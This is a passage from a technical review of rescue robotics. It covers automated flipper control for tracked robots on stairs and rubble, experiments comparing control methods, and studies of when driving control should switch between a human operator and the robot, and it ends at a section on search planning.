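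An operator controlling the robot by hand has to judge tilt, contact and balance through its cameras throughout those 40 seconds. Guarnieri, Debenest and colleagues (2009) argue in *HELIOS Carrier* that robots should automate motion on stairs as far as possible, so that operators can concentrate on finding survivors instead of keeping the vehicle stable. Some controllers automate this motion with less information than Endo and colleagues' method requires. Ferraz and Ventura (2009), in *Robust Autonomous Stair Climbing by a Tracked Robot Using Accelerometer Sensors*, used only the robot's forward and sideways tilt. Mourikis, Trawny and colleagues used a gyroscope and a camera to keep a tracked robot straight and centred on stairs, without giving the software the stairs' dimensions.

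### Reflexes, maps and learning

Rubble has no regular steps, so the controller has to react to the ground or measure it. Japanese researchers tried both in the 2000s. In *Semi-autonomous Control System for Rescue Crawler Robot*, Morimura, Ohno and Tadokoro (2006) examined rules for climbing a bump, meant to reduce the operator's labour. In *Semi-autonomous control system of rescue crawler robot having flippers*, Ohno, Morimura and colleagues (2007) tested reflexes that moved the flippers in response to sensor readings, which got a robot called Aladdin over unknown steps.

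A robot can also detect the ground from the force on its flippers. Endo and colleagues describe a method from Ohno's group that estimates this force from each flipper's motor current and lets the flipper yield so that it stays in contact with the ground. Friction in the gears distorts the estimate. A lower gear ratio reduces this error but leaves the flipper with less power to lift the robot. *Semi-autonomous Flippers Control to Assist a Crawler Robot* (Michikawa and Matsuno, 2025) uses a similar principle. The robot controls how hard its flippers press against the ground, and the operator sets one target angle for all four.

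Measuring the terrain lets a robot move its flippers before they touch anything. *Semi-autonomous operation of tracked vehicles on rough terrain* (Okada, Nagatani and Yoshida, 2009) describes a robot that set its flippers using laser scanners on both sides, so the operator only had to give a direction. *Shared Autonomy System for Turning Tracked Vehicles on Rough Terrain* (Okada, Nagatani and colleagues, 2010) extends this to turning. *Shared autonomy system for tracked vehicles on rough terrain* (Okada, Nagatani and colleagues, 2011) describes combining slices from two or three scanners into a three-dimensional model of the ground.

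This division of work sends the operator's and the software's commands to different motors, so they can't cancel each other out as they can in blended steering. The commands can still be badly timed, for example if the operator drives on before the flippers are in position.

The work was close to practice because Okada, Nagatani and Yoshida were at Tohoku University, which, according to Nuclear Engineering International, helped develop Quince, a robot with four independent flippers that began survey missions at Fukushima in June 2011. In *Automatic Flipper Control for Crawler Type Rescue Robot*, Kono, Isayama and colleagues (2024) consider the results of Ohno's and Okada's groups useful but want tests on a wider range of shapes and conditions, since nobody knows in advance what a disaster site will look like.

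Later designs fall into three broad groups. The simplest uses preset flipper positions, which firefighters used in the European project NIFTi. The operator picks a position with one button instead of setting four angles, but has only a few to choose from.

Other controllers calculate the flipper angles from a map of the terrain. *Configuration-Space Flipper Planning for Rescue Robots* (Yuan, Wang and Schwertfeger, 2019) represents the robot, seen from the side, as three straight lines (front flipper, body and rear flipper) and thickens the ground by the radius of the tracks to compensate. Three numbers then describe the robot's posture at a step: the distance from its rear joint to the step, the height of that joint and the angle of the front flipper. The program moves the robot towards the step one centimetre at a time, each time choosing the possible and safe posture closest to the current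 one. A safe posture keeps the body on the ground or in contact with the edge of the step. Near the top, the front flipper must also touch the upper surface so that the robot doesn't drop suddenly.

Yuan and colleagues' small robot climbed steps of up to 9.5 cm. It still climbed when the researchers turned the step by as much as 40 degrees, although the plan was for a straight approach. It did not always end up exactly in the planned position, because the program measured how far the tracks had turned and did not correct for slipping.

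Learned controllers replace such rules with training. In imitation learning, a neural network copies a skilled operator. In reinforcement learning, it tries many movements and receives rewards for good ones. In *Acquisition of Flipper Motion in Step-Climbing of Tracked Robot Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, the software receives the height of a step, the distance to it and the current flipper angles. It then outputs changes to the front and rear angles and receives a reward for getting over the step. A learned controller can choose among presets or set each flipper directly.

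### Six methods on thirteen obstacles

Many designers assumed, without checking, that automatic flippers would reduce the operator's load. Číhala and colleagues tested this by rebuilding five existing flipper control methods, adding one of their own, and comparing all six on a simulated four-track robot. The course had 13 obstacles made from pallets, stairs and ramps. An experienced operator drove as well as possible with each method, always steering and setting the speed by hand.

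Their own method is semi-autonomous. It relies mainly on a ground-clearance rule, which keeps the robot's belly off the ground:

flipper speed = p · (target gap − actual gap)

The gap is the smallest distance between the robot's underside and the ground, and p sets how strongly the flippers respond. Suppose the target is 7 cm and p is 10 radians per second for each metre of error. If a pallet edge reduces the gap to 4 cm, the flippers push down at 0.3 radians (17 degrees) per second until they have lifted the body. If the gap grows too large, they swing back up.

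The ground-clearance rule responds only to ground already under the robot, so it won't raise the front flippers for an obstacle ahead. To raise them, the operator switches the front pair to a rule that lines them up with the steepest part of the terrain directly in front. The rear flippers always follow the ground-clearance rule.

Číhala and colleagues scored the quality of each crossing by averaging a score for shocks to the robot's body and a score for ground clearance. They divided each obstacle into ten stretches and used the worst reading from each, so one hard bump could not ruin the score for the whole crossing. They measured the operator's load by how long the operator held the controls. A failed crossing received the worst possible scores, 0 for quality and 1 for load. The last column of the table averages the published load scores for only the obstacles that the robot crossed.

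| How the flippers move | Obstacles crossed | Quality (higher is better) | Load (lower is better) | Load without failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator moves each flipper | 13 | 0.774 | 0.553 | 0.55 |
| Operator picks presets | 7 | 0.373 | 0.644 | 0.34 |
| Operator picks presets, robot frees itself when stuck | 13 | 0.723 | 0.356 | 0.36 |
| Semi-autonomous | 13 | 0.738 | 0.400 | 0.40 |
| Network picks presets, robot frees itself when stuck | 13 | 0.704 | 0.357 | 0.36 |
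| Network moves each flipper | 6 | 0.322 | 0.683 | 0.31 |

Manual control gave the best quality, and the semi-autonomous method came close with a clearly lower operator load. Presets did almost as well once the robot had a reflex for freeing itself, which pushes all four flippers down when the tracks are running but the robot isn't moving. With it, the presets handled all 13 obstacles instead of seven, and the load was even lower than with the semi-autonomous method. But the reflex only acts after the robot gets stuck, often with its belly on the ground. Once free, the robot may drive straight back into the same position, which happened repeatedly on long, narrow obstacles.

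Operators' measured effort was nearly the same whether a network chose the presets (0.357) or they chose the presets themselves (0.356). They steered the robot in both cases, and steering probably accounted for most of the remaining effort.

Číhala and colleagues conclude that poor automation produces a higher load because the operator has to make up for its mistakes. In this experiment, though, the network that moved each flipper had one of the two worst load scores because of the penalty for its seven failures. On the six obstacles it did cross, its average load was 0.31, compared with 0.53 for fully manual control on the same six. The scores therefore don't show that unreliable automation is nearly as much work as driving by hand. Číhala and colleagues' evidence for that is their experience in the field, which is plausible, but they give no measurements of it.

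The comparison also depends heavily on one skilled person. Inexperienced operators who moved each flipper by hand performed clearly worse and had a high workload. As with help in avoiding obstacles, beginners may benefit most from automatic flippers.

### What the load score leaves out

To compare obstacles of different lengths, Číhala and colleagues convert the time spent pressing controls into a score between 0 and 1. The formula they print is

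N = 2 − 2 / (1 + e^(−x/m))

where x is the pressing time and m is the least that the obstacle requires. With no pressing at all, this gives 1. At the minimum m it gives 0.54, and at twice the minimum 0.24. The score therefore falls as the operator does more work, yet the paper treats low scores as a light load and gives failures a 1.

The published scores are most likely 1 − N. The minimum would then score 0.46 and twice the minimum 0.76. This fits the paper's description of its hardest obstacle for manual control, which scored 0.76, but two of the other manual scores (0.42 and 0.37) are below the supposed minimum. If this reading is right, the drop from 0.55 to 0.40 means roughly a third less pressing. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them.

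Controller layout also affects the score. To move one flipper by hand, the operator holds a button and pushes a stick, and the measure counts both. Selecting a preset counts only as a short tap, however long the operator spent choosing it. Some of the apparent advantage of presets and automation may therefore come from the layout. The measure also counts the driving stick for as long as the operator holds it, so a slow, careful crossing can look like hard work.

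The score's most important omission is still monitoring, and leaving it out favours the automatic methods. An experimenter could test whether automation frees attention for the search by having operators look for victims in the camera images while the robot climbs, and counting how many they miss with each method.

### Levelling the body without a map

The ground-clearance rule shares another weakness with most automatic flipper controllers. It depends on the height of the ground under the robot, where the robot's body blocks its sensors. The software therefore has to store the heights it measured ahead of the robot and shift them backwards in the map as the robot advances.

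Any error in the estimated movement puts the map in the wrong place. If the tracks slip and the robot moves 40 cm while the software estimates 50 cm, a step edge on the map will be 10 cm out of position, and the flippers may push down too early or too late. This drift is worst on loose, uneven ground, where the robot needs its flippers most.

The follow-up study *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller meant to avoid the problem. Its only inputs are the robot's tilt, its flipper angles and a signal indicating whether the robot is moving. The controller does two calculations twenty times a second.

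One calculation keeps the body level. The further the robot has tilted, and the longer it has stayed tilted, the faster the flippers move to level it. If the nose is too high, the front flippers swing up and the rear ones push down. If the left side is too low, the left flippers push down and the right ones swing up. Each flipper's speed is the sum of the front-to-back and side-to-side corrections.

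The other calculation frees the robot when it gets stuck. The software treats the robot as stuck if its commanded speed is above 0.1 m/s but its position has varied by less than 2 mm (as a standard deviation) over the last half-second. For a robot driving in a straight line, that means moving slower than about 1.4 cm/s. All four flippers then push down to lift the body. If the robot is still stuck after eight seconds, the flippers rise for 2.5 seconds, then push down again. When the robot is moving normally, this part of the controller gently raises the flippers.

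The levelling and digging calculations can conflict when the robot is both tilted and stuck. The controller lets digging slow a levelling movement by at most half. Suppose the levelling command is to swing one flipper up at 0.4 radians per second, and the digging command is to swing it down at 2. The controller cuts the digging command to 0.2, so the flipper still swings up, at 0.2 radians per second. When the body is almost level, the controller applies the digging command in full.

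The controller still uses the laser scanner to detect movement, but it compares positions only over half a second, so errors can't build up as they do in a map. Číhala and colleagues expect this signal to be less reliable where the laser has few features to track.

They compared the new controller with 12 map-based ones and with an expert operator. In simulation, each controller drove a 12-obstacle course ten times. On a real robot, each crossed a pallet ten times with a given map. The quality score now included body tilt as well as shocks and clearance, so these scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones.

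In simulation, the operator scored 0.89 by moving each flipper by hand. The new controller scored 0.84 when the simulator supplied exact positions and 0.82 with the robot's own estimates, and no map-based controller did better. On the real pallet, the operator scored 0.81, and presets chosen by the operator scored the same. The best automatic controller there, a version of Yuan and colleagues' planner adapted to this robot, scored 0.72. The new controller scored 0.70, the second-best result among controllers using the robot's own sensors. Simple levelling and digging can therefore roughly match much more elaborate planning, but neither matched the operator.

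These scores are weak evidence of which controllers could have crossed the obstacles unaided, because the experimenters let the new controller's digging routine free the robot whenever a map-based controller stalled. In simulation, most of the controllers needed this help for 7% to 15% of the distance.

In simulation, every controller did worse with the robot's own map than with a perfect one, though for most the loss was small. On the real pallet, the map's error peaked at five times its simulated level, and the share of map squares that were wrong by more than 10 cm was 15 times higher. The experimenters reset the map before every obstacle, so errors would probably be larger after a long drive through a building.

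An inaccurate map can make a controller choose the wrong flipper position. In one demonstration, the laser could not penetrate the tall grass hiding a log, so the map showed the top of the grass as solid ground, with a gap where the log lay. Yuan and colleagues' planner treated the gap as a drop and lowered the front flippers, which slid under the log and trapped the robot. The new controller, which used no map, kept the flippers in their normal position and drove over the log. The demonstration covered only one log and two controllers, but similar mistakes seem plausible in rubble covered by loose insulation or torn carpet.

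Without a map, the new controller can raise the body only after the obstacle is underneath it, and its ground clearance on the real pallet was poor. Stairs might pose a different problem, because Endo and colleagues' robot lies along the slope for stability, while the new controller is designed to hold the body level. The simulated course included a staircase, but the published averages combine it with 11 other obstacles.

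### The view from outside

In both studies, the manual driver watched the robot from outside. A rescue operator usually can't, because the robot is inside a building and the operator has only its cameras and perhaps a drawing of its flippers.

In simulation, the best automatic controllers did about as well as the operator at limiting shocks and tilt. Most of the operator's advantage came from ground clearance, where the operator scored 0.87 and the controllers scored between 0.61 and 0.75. A driver watching from outside can see a pallet edge approaching the robot's belly and push the flippers down in time, but forward-facing cameras don't show this. Even from outside, the robot's body always hid at least one flipper, which Číhala and colleagues blame for some of the shocks in their 2025 test.

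The manual scores are therefore better seen as what a skilled person can achieve with an excellent view. With onboard cameras and a delayed link, the same person would probably do worse, while the automatic controllers would do just as well because they don't use the operator's view. Automation might then outperform manual control, but neither study tested this.

The follow-up doesn't show whether its controller relieves the operator, either. The robot drove and steered itself at a constant speed in all the automatic runs, and nobody measured an operator's workload. An operator using the controller would no longer need to move the flippers by hand, but might still have to watch for when it starts digging in the wrong place.

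### Legs instead of flippers

Legged robots automate more of the movement, because nobody could control all their joints by hand. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, has 12 powered joints. The operator steers with a joystick, and the software places the feet. Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* lists its limits as slopes of 30 degrees, single steps of 30 cm and stairs that meet US building standards, typically with a rise of 7 inches (18 cm). The robot also needs at least 2 lux of light, so a dark building could be a problem without lamps.

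Spot's software also handles some emergencies on stairs. According to Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot software release version 3.1*, if the robot loses its radio link or its battery runs critically low, it leaves the stairs before it sits down and switches off. It generally walks down unless it has already reached the top landing. Users can turn this behaviour off.

Cheaper robots need more help from the operator. The Unitree Go2 will probably topple on steps higher than 16 cm, according to the University of Melbourne's user guide, *Advanced operations*. Steps on a typical US staircase are higher than that. On lower stairs, the robot's standard mode uses short steps that may or may not catch the next edge, and the operator has to make small corrections to match the robot's stride to the stairs. Turning the robot 45 degrees while it keeps moving may help.

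Even a robot that climbs stairs automatically may need constant supervision. If a Lenovo robot behaves abnormally during an automatic climb, the company's *Precautions* tell the operator to switch to manual mode immediately, steer the robot back to the middle of the staircase with the joystick and then guide it to level ground. An operator who has to be ready to do that can't spend the climb searching the camera images for victims.

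## Who should decide when control passes between operator and robot?

An operator who can hand the driving to the robot also has to decide when to do so and when to take it back. These decisions often come up while the operator is busy with something else. An operator describing a victim's position to the rest of the team may not notice that the robot has stood still for half a minute. Software can easily detect the standstill, but it can't tell whether the operator has forgotten the robot or stopped it on purpose to look at something.

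In human-initiative switching, the operator decides when control passes, and usually knows why the robot is slow. In robot-initiative switching, the decision is made by software, which never gets distracted. Mixed-initiative switching allows either to switch control. Papers don't always use these names. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024), for instance, reserves "adjustable autonomy" for designs in which only people can switch and "sliding autonomy" for those in which the machine can.

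### When only the operator can switch

Much of the experimental evidence comes from one group at the University of Birmingham. *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people do better with two levels of autonomy than with one. Twenty-four people, 23 of whom produced usable data, drove a simulated wheeled robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back, using the camera picture and a complete map. Everyone did one run with only a joystick, one by clicking destinations for the robot to drive to, and one in which they could switch between the two with a button.

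The experimenters disrupted the robot's driving and the operator's in turn. In one part of the maze, they added random noise to the robot's laser readings, which impaired its obstacle avoidance and its estimate of its own position. In another part, they gave the operator ten cards, each showing a pair of three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the two were the same object rotated or mirror images. Each disturbance came once on the way out and once on the way back, and the two never overlapped. Operators had to put the cards before driving, because in pilot runs people free to divide their effort had ignored the cards or guessed so that they could keep driving.

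| Average per run | Joystick only | Autonomous only | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time for ten cards (seconds) | 41.7 | 39.5 | 39.3 |
| Wrong answers on ten cards | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| NASA-TLX (lower is easier) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Operators who could switch were the fastest, and they had as few collisions as the robot did by itself. Switching saved only 16 seconds (4%) compared with the joystick, but it reduced collisions by about three quarters. Recordings showed that most of the joystick collisions happened while people were trying to drive and answer the cards at the same time, which they no longer had to do when they could press a button to hand over the driving.

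Deciding when to switch seems to take some effort. Participants rated the autonomous runs as the easiest, although these were also the slowest. They described switching as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many preferred it. Performance on the card task did not differ significantly among the three modes. The same people had needed only 33.2 seconds for ten cards when they had no robot to supervise, so even a robot driving itself took some of their attention.

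The design of the experiment favours switching, because one of the two drivers was always in good condition. In thick smoke, the laser and the camera might fail together, leaving no good driver to switch to. The participants had also trained until they could complete an obstacle course in each mode without a collision. The experiment does show that trained people can choose well between two drivers when one is clearly better.

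Operators sometimes also take over because they feel that the robot is driving badly. Chiou's 2017 thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, describes an operator who switched 37 times in a single run because he kept taking over for a moment at places such as sharp corners.

### How the robot measures a struggling driver

To start a switch, a robot needs some sign that the current driver is doing badly. The mixed-initiative switcher that Chiou and colleagues built next compares the robot's progress with that of an ideal driver. In the background, a route planner uses the map to find the shortest route to the operator's chosen destination and continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving along it. The planner ignores sensor noise and any obstacle missing from the map, so the speed it calculates is an upper limit on what a real driver could achieve.

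The software then subtracts the robot's actual speed:

e = ideal speed − actual speed

This raw error jumps about, since every driver slows down briefly at corners. The software therefore smooths it, giving each new reading a weight of 6%:

E = 0.06 · e + 0.94 · (previous E)

In the first version, whenever E rose above 0.07 m/s, the robot took over if the operator was driving and handed control back if the robot was driving.

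Suppose the operator lets go of the joystick to answer the cards. The robot's top speed is 0.4 m/s, but a stationary robot's raw error is only 0.1 m/s, because acceleration limits keep it from changing speed by more than that in one step. E starts at zero and rises to 0.006 after one update, 0.046 after ten and 0.069 after 19. On the twentieth update it reaches 0.071, and the robot takes over. At ten updates a second, that would be two seconds after the operator let go.

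For any constant error, the smoothed value after n updates is

E = e · (1 − 0.94ⁿ)

A raw error of 0.08 m/s would take 34 updates to trigger a switch, and an error of 0.07 or less never would, so the rule allows for a driver who is always a little slow. A short pause doesn't trigger a switch either, because five updates at the maximum error raise E only to 0.027, and E fades once the robot moves again. A drawback of capping the error is that a robot moving steadily at 0.2 m/s when it could do 0.4 would have the same raw error as one standing still, because the planner would output 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

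Chiou and colleagues chose the weight of 0.06 and the threshold of 0.07 to match when operators switched control in the 2016 experiment. They replayed those runs through the software with many combinations of the two numbers and compared its proposed switches with the moments when the operators had pressed the button. Each combination's error score was the total of the time differences plus a penalty for every proposed switch that had no human one near it. For example, if an operator had switched at 60 and 130 seconds and the software proposed 63, 128 and 200, the score would be 3 + 2 + one penalty. They chose the combination with the lowest score over all the runs.

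### From a threshold to fuzzy rules

In a small pilot test, the plain threshold caused far too many switches, and Chiou and colleagues dropped it as "intrusive and impractical". The data behind it may have been part of the problem. If operators often switch for reasons unrelated to poor progress, a rule based on their behavior will also switch when there is no need.

The replacement uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to several categories at once. A smoothed error of up to 0.035 m/s counts fully as small, one between 0.055 and 0.065 fully as medium, and one above 0.085 fully as large. In between, the categories overlap. An error of 0.07, for instance, is 67% medium and 25% large. The switcher then applies three rules:

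- If the error is small or medium, leave control where it is.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave control where it is.

The third rule exists because a reversing robot is probably backing out of a tight spot, and switching control between operator and robot partway through could cause a collision.

If the rule with the strongest support wins, the overlapping categories change little. "Large" overtakes "medium" at about 0.074 m/s, so a neglected robot would take over after 22 updates instead of 20. The rule about reversing is probably the more important addition. The final switcher also restarts its error calculation after every switch and can't switch again for a couple of seconds. Chiou and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so it is hard to say which of them made the switcher usable.

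The method also assumes that the map is roughly right and that the other driver can do better. The first assumption is reasonable in an intact building with a floor plan. After a collapse, the planner might calculate the speed as if a corridor were clear when it is full of debris. The robot would then look slow whoever was driving, and the switcher could pass control back and forth without any benefit.

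### Operator, robot or either

To compare the three kinds of switching, Chiou and colleagues invited the participants of the 2016 experiment back, and 16 came. They drove through the same simulated maze, with the same laser noise and type of cards. Each person did one run in which only the robot could switch and one in which either the robot or the operator could, and the order varied between people. For human-initiative switching, Chiou and colleagues reused these 16 people's earlier runs. Whenever the mode switched, an aircraft's engine-failure alarm sounded, a synthetic voice named the new mode and a message appeared on the screen.

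| Average per run | Operator switches | Robot switches | Either switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 418.5 | 392.3 | 374.2 |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time for ten cards (seconds) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| NASA-TLX (lower is easier) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| Switches started by the robot | none | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Mixed-initiative switching was 44 seconds faster than human-initiative switching, and people found it clearly easier. The differences in collisions were too small to be significant.

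The robot's own switches seem unlikely to have saved so much time. The robot started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed run, and for four of the 16 people it started none. The operators made the other 12.3, slightly more than when only they could switch. To account for the whole gain, each of the robot's switches would have had to save about 34 seconds. A switch could save that much if the operator would otherwise have left the robot standing still for almost an entire set of cards. But the operators always had a button for handing control to the robot, and in their earlier runs they had let it drive for 58% of the time.

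Chiou and colleagues suggest that the switcher also helped indirectly, by giving people the confidence to ignore the robot. One participant said that if the robot was neglected, "at least it will do something meaningful". In the mixed and robot-initiative runs, people did the cards about as fast as they did without a robot (34 seconds). This fits the suggested explanation, but people may also have become better at the cards.

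The experiment's main weakness is that everyone did the human-initiative runs seven months before the others, with less experience of the maze, the robot and the cards. Varying the order of the two later runs can't correct for this difference in practice.

The comparison between the two new conditions is more reliable. Letting both the operator and the robot switch control, rather than the robot alone, saved 18 seconds but slightly increased workload (a difference of borderline significance). This comparison may still be biased towards the mixed condition, because participants had practised choosing when to switch in the earlier experiment and could use that skill only when they had the button.

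With robot-initiative switching, people managed with about three switches and were still faster than in their own earlier runs. Many of the switches people make themselves therefore probably don't make them faster, and seem to be a matter of personal style. People who had switched often in 2016 did so again in the mixed condition (correlation 0.85), even though the robot could now make some of the switches for them.

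People also reported the lowest workload when they did not have to decide when to switch control, as in the autonomous runs of 2016. But an operator with nothing to decide may lose track of what the robot is doing.

### How much of the gain was practice?

A later experiment separated the effects of practice from those of the type of switching. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) had ten people use human-initiative switching and ten others use mixed-initiative switching, so nobody carried experience from one to the other. After 20 to 25 minutes of training, each person drove to a victim and back five times in a larger simulated arena. The laser noise and the shape-matching task each occurred once per run, for 30 seconds, at unpredictable moments.

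| Average per run | Operator switches, first run | Operator switches, fifth run | Either switches, first run | Either switches, fifth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 290.8 | 280.1 | 291.5 | 281.6 |
| Switches | 4.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Switches started by the robot | none | none | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of time the robot drove | 84% | 79% | 71% | 77% |

The two groups performed almost equally throughout. Each had only ten people, but by the fifth run their times were similar enough to rule out a large advantage. The published averages and spreads imply that mixed-initiative switching was at best about four seconds faster than human-initiative switching and at worst about seven seconds slower. An 11% gain, as in the earlier experiment, would have been about 30 seconds. The workload advantage also disappeared. The mixed group's average NASA-TLX score was 37.5, compared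 with 31.0 for the other group, though this difference was not significant.

Both groups finished about 10 seconds, or just under 4%, faster in the fifth run than in the first. They were probably still learning, since an experimenter who knew the system well took 273 seconds with one kind of switching and 272 with the other. If practice had the same effect in the earlier maze, it would explain about 15 of the 44 seconds. It could explain more, though, because the people who came back after seven months had more experience than a few repeated runs would give, including two rounds of training.

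The switcher was also needed less in the later experiment. The robot was driving most of the time in both groups, compared with about half the time in the earlier mixed runs, so it was less likely to be idle when the shapes appeared. Chiou and colleagues conclude that practice explains part of the earlier gain, and they suspect that mixed-initiative switching would show more benefit in a harder task. They may be right, but their test of the same switcher on a real robot also showed no clear advantage over human-initiative switching.

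They also saw a possible benefit in the shape-matching scores. The mixed group improved from 6.6 correct answers before driving to 8.5 in its fifth run, while the other group improved only from 9.0 to 9.4. People in the mixed group may have learned to rely on the switcher and concentrate on the shapes. But that group started much lower and still finished behind the other, so ordinary practice would explain its improvement just as well.

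The experienced operator let the robot drive only about 60% of the time, less than the participants did, and the robot never started a switch during that person's mixed run. In the earlier experiment, people who spent more of a mixed run in autonomous mode tended to have worse combined scores for time and collisions. A skilled operator on an easy route may therefore gain little from software that takes over the driving.

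People came to accept the robot's part in the decision even without a gain in speed. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 20 people after every run. In the mixed group, trust in the robot and the sense that operator and robot understood each other grew over successive runs.

Mixed-initiative switching may also help in emergencies, regardless of its effect on average speed. If the radio link fails or the operator is hurt, a robot with the authority to switch can carry on or drive back instead of waiting for a command. This benefit is plausible but unmeasured, because none of these experiments included such an emergency.

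### Switching when the operator is overloaded

The Birmingham switcher relies on the robot's speed, so it can detect an overloaded operator only after the robot has slowed down. Software could instead estimate the operator's workload and change the level of autonomy before the driving gets worse.

In *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (2015), Giele, Mioch and colleagues used a simulated search to test software that divides work between operator and robot. The software estimates how much of the time the operator is busy, how often they switch tasks, and how mentally demanding the work is. When the combination of these estimates indicates a problem, such as overload or underload, the software scores each possible division of the work and chooses the one with the highest score.

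score = (workload score + switching score) / 2

Both parts run from 0 to 1. The workload score is 1 if the software predicts that the operator will be neither overloaded nor underloaded. For an overloaded operator, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 over five minutes. For an underloaded operator, the same fall takes fifteen minutes. The switching score is 1 if the task stays as it is, 0.5 if the robot takes on more of it, and 0.2 if the operator takes on more. The switching score drops by up to 0.25 if the software has already moved the task within the last five minutes.

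When the operator has only one task, the formula relieves overload sooner than it returns work to a bored operator. After 150 seconds of overload, changing nothing scores (0.25 + 1)/2, or 0.625. Giving the robot more autonomy, if that is expected to end the overload, scores (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75, so the software does it. For a bored operator, getting some of the work back scores only 0.6, and the score for changing nothing takes nine minutes to fall that low.

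The people in the experiment had four tasks: navigating, avoiding obstacles, recognising victims and processing information. The software averages the switching score over all of a person's tasks, so changing one of the four hardly lowers it. This removes most of the protection against frequent changes. If a single change is expected to solve the problem, the software makes it as soon as the problem state begins, even if it moved the same task a moment earlier.

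Twelve people did three 15-minute searches of a virtual office building after an earthquake, and a thirteenth did one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the timing of the software's changes to who did what at 2.65 on average, and the appropriateness of those changes at 2.10. They found it hard to trust the software and to have no say in its decisions. Giele and colleagues still call the results encouraging, because two of the three workload estimates shifted in the predicted direction after a change. Both correlations were weak, and even the stronger one was 0.43, so the prediction accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. Nobody searched the building without the software for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

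Some of the dissatisfaction may come from using the same limits for everyone, since a workload that overloads one person may be normal for another. Such workload estimates are also hard to check. In *Estimating an operator's cognitive state in real time* (2012), Colin, Mioch and colleagues tested an earlier version, which updated its diagnosis every second, in a rescue task. The participants' workload varied too little to show whether the diagnosis was right.

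### Is the operator looking?

A simpler approach is to check whether the operator is paying attention to the screen. In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) added a cheap webcam to the Birmingham switcher. Software estimates which way the operator's head is turned and smooths the estimates. If the operator is facing away from the screen, the robot drives itself, and this rule overrides the speed rules.

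The new rule corrects a fault in the original switcher. Suppose the robot is driving, noise in its laser slows it down, and the operator is busy with the shapes on a second screen. The original switcher would measure poor progress and hand control to the operator, who couldn't use it. With the webcam, the robot keeps driving, because it would make no progress if it had to wait for the operator.

Petousakis and colleagues tested this situation by making the two disturbances overlap. Eight people explored a simulated arena with each version of the switcher. With the original, some of them complained when the robot handed back control in the middle of the shapes, and this did not happen with the webcam version. Workload fell from 34.9 with the original to 30.4 with the webcam, and switches fell from 6.4 to 5.5, while the time to finish stayed at about 243 seconds. These differences were small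 and not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people.

Head direction is also a poor guide to where the operator's attention is. In the experiment, the distraction was on a different screen, so people had to turn away to deal with it. But a rescue operator studying a possible victim looks straight at the robot's camera picture. The webcam would register this person as available to drive, at the moment when it might be most useful for the robot to take over.

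The group next designed a switcher to cover more of these cases. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes this switcher, which uses both the operator's attention and an estimate of where the operator wants to go. In a test with 13 people, it led to fewer switches and fewer collisions than the original switcher, but did not significantly change the time taken or the workload.

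Other researchers measure the operator's physical responses. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a screen that shows blinks, facial temperature and the skin's electrical response while people control robots, with the aim of adapting to their workload. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses the operator's estimated emotional state to decide when a two-armed robot should offer guidance. People performed about as well as they did with manual control and felt about as much in charge. The task was precise handling with two arms, so the results are weak evidence about driving through rubble.

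Physiological signals may not measure what the operator would call workload. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people who followed a path with a remotely controlled robot reported less load when it had more autonomy, but physiological measurements and a secondary task did not show the same pattern. A robot that switches according to skin response could therefore take over from someone who feels fine, or fail to take over from someone who is struggling. When measures disagree, a system that switches control automatically has to follow one of them or have a rule for combining them.

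### Asking before switching

The software could also propose a switch and leave the decision to the operator. Baker and Yanco described such a robot in 2004 but, according to Chiou and colleagues, did not test it in an experiment. *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2022) has the operator and the robot negotiate a handover, so that neither takes control unilaterally. An operator in the middle of a tight turn could then refuse to give up control, and the robot could insist if the situation was critical.

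In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib ask more generally when, how and under what conditions a person should step in. Their framework is so far only a concept and doesn't settle how much a robot should ask of a busy operator.

An overloaded operator may not have the attention to answer every proposal from the software. Giele and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise in which the software decides by itself only if the operator's workload is high, and otherwise just makes suggestions. The operator could also agree in advance which tasks the robot may take over and when, leaving fewer decisions to make during a search.

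## Can the robot also take over planning the search?

The operator usually decides where the robot should search next, even when the robot drives itself. Yazıcıoğlu (2025), in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, notes that rescue robots have so far had autonomy mainly in lower-level tasks. Planning a search involves calculation, such as finding an efficient route that covers every unsearched area, but it also depends on information that only people may have, such as a missing hiker's habit of following streams.

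### Planning a drone's route

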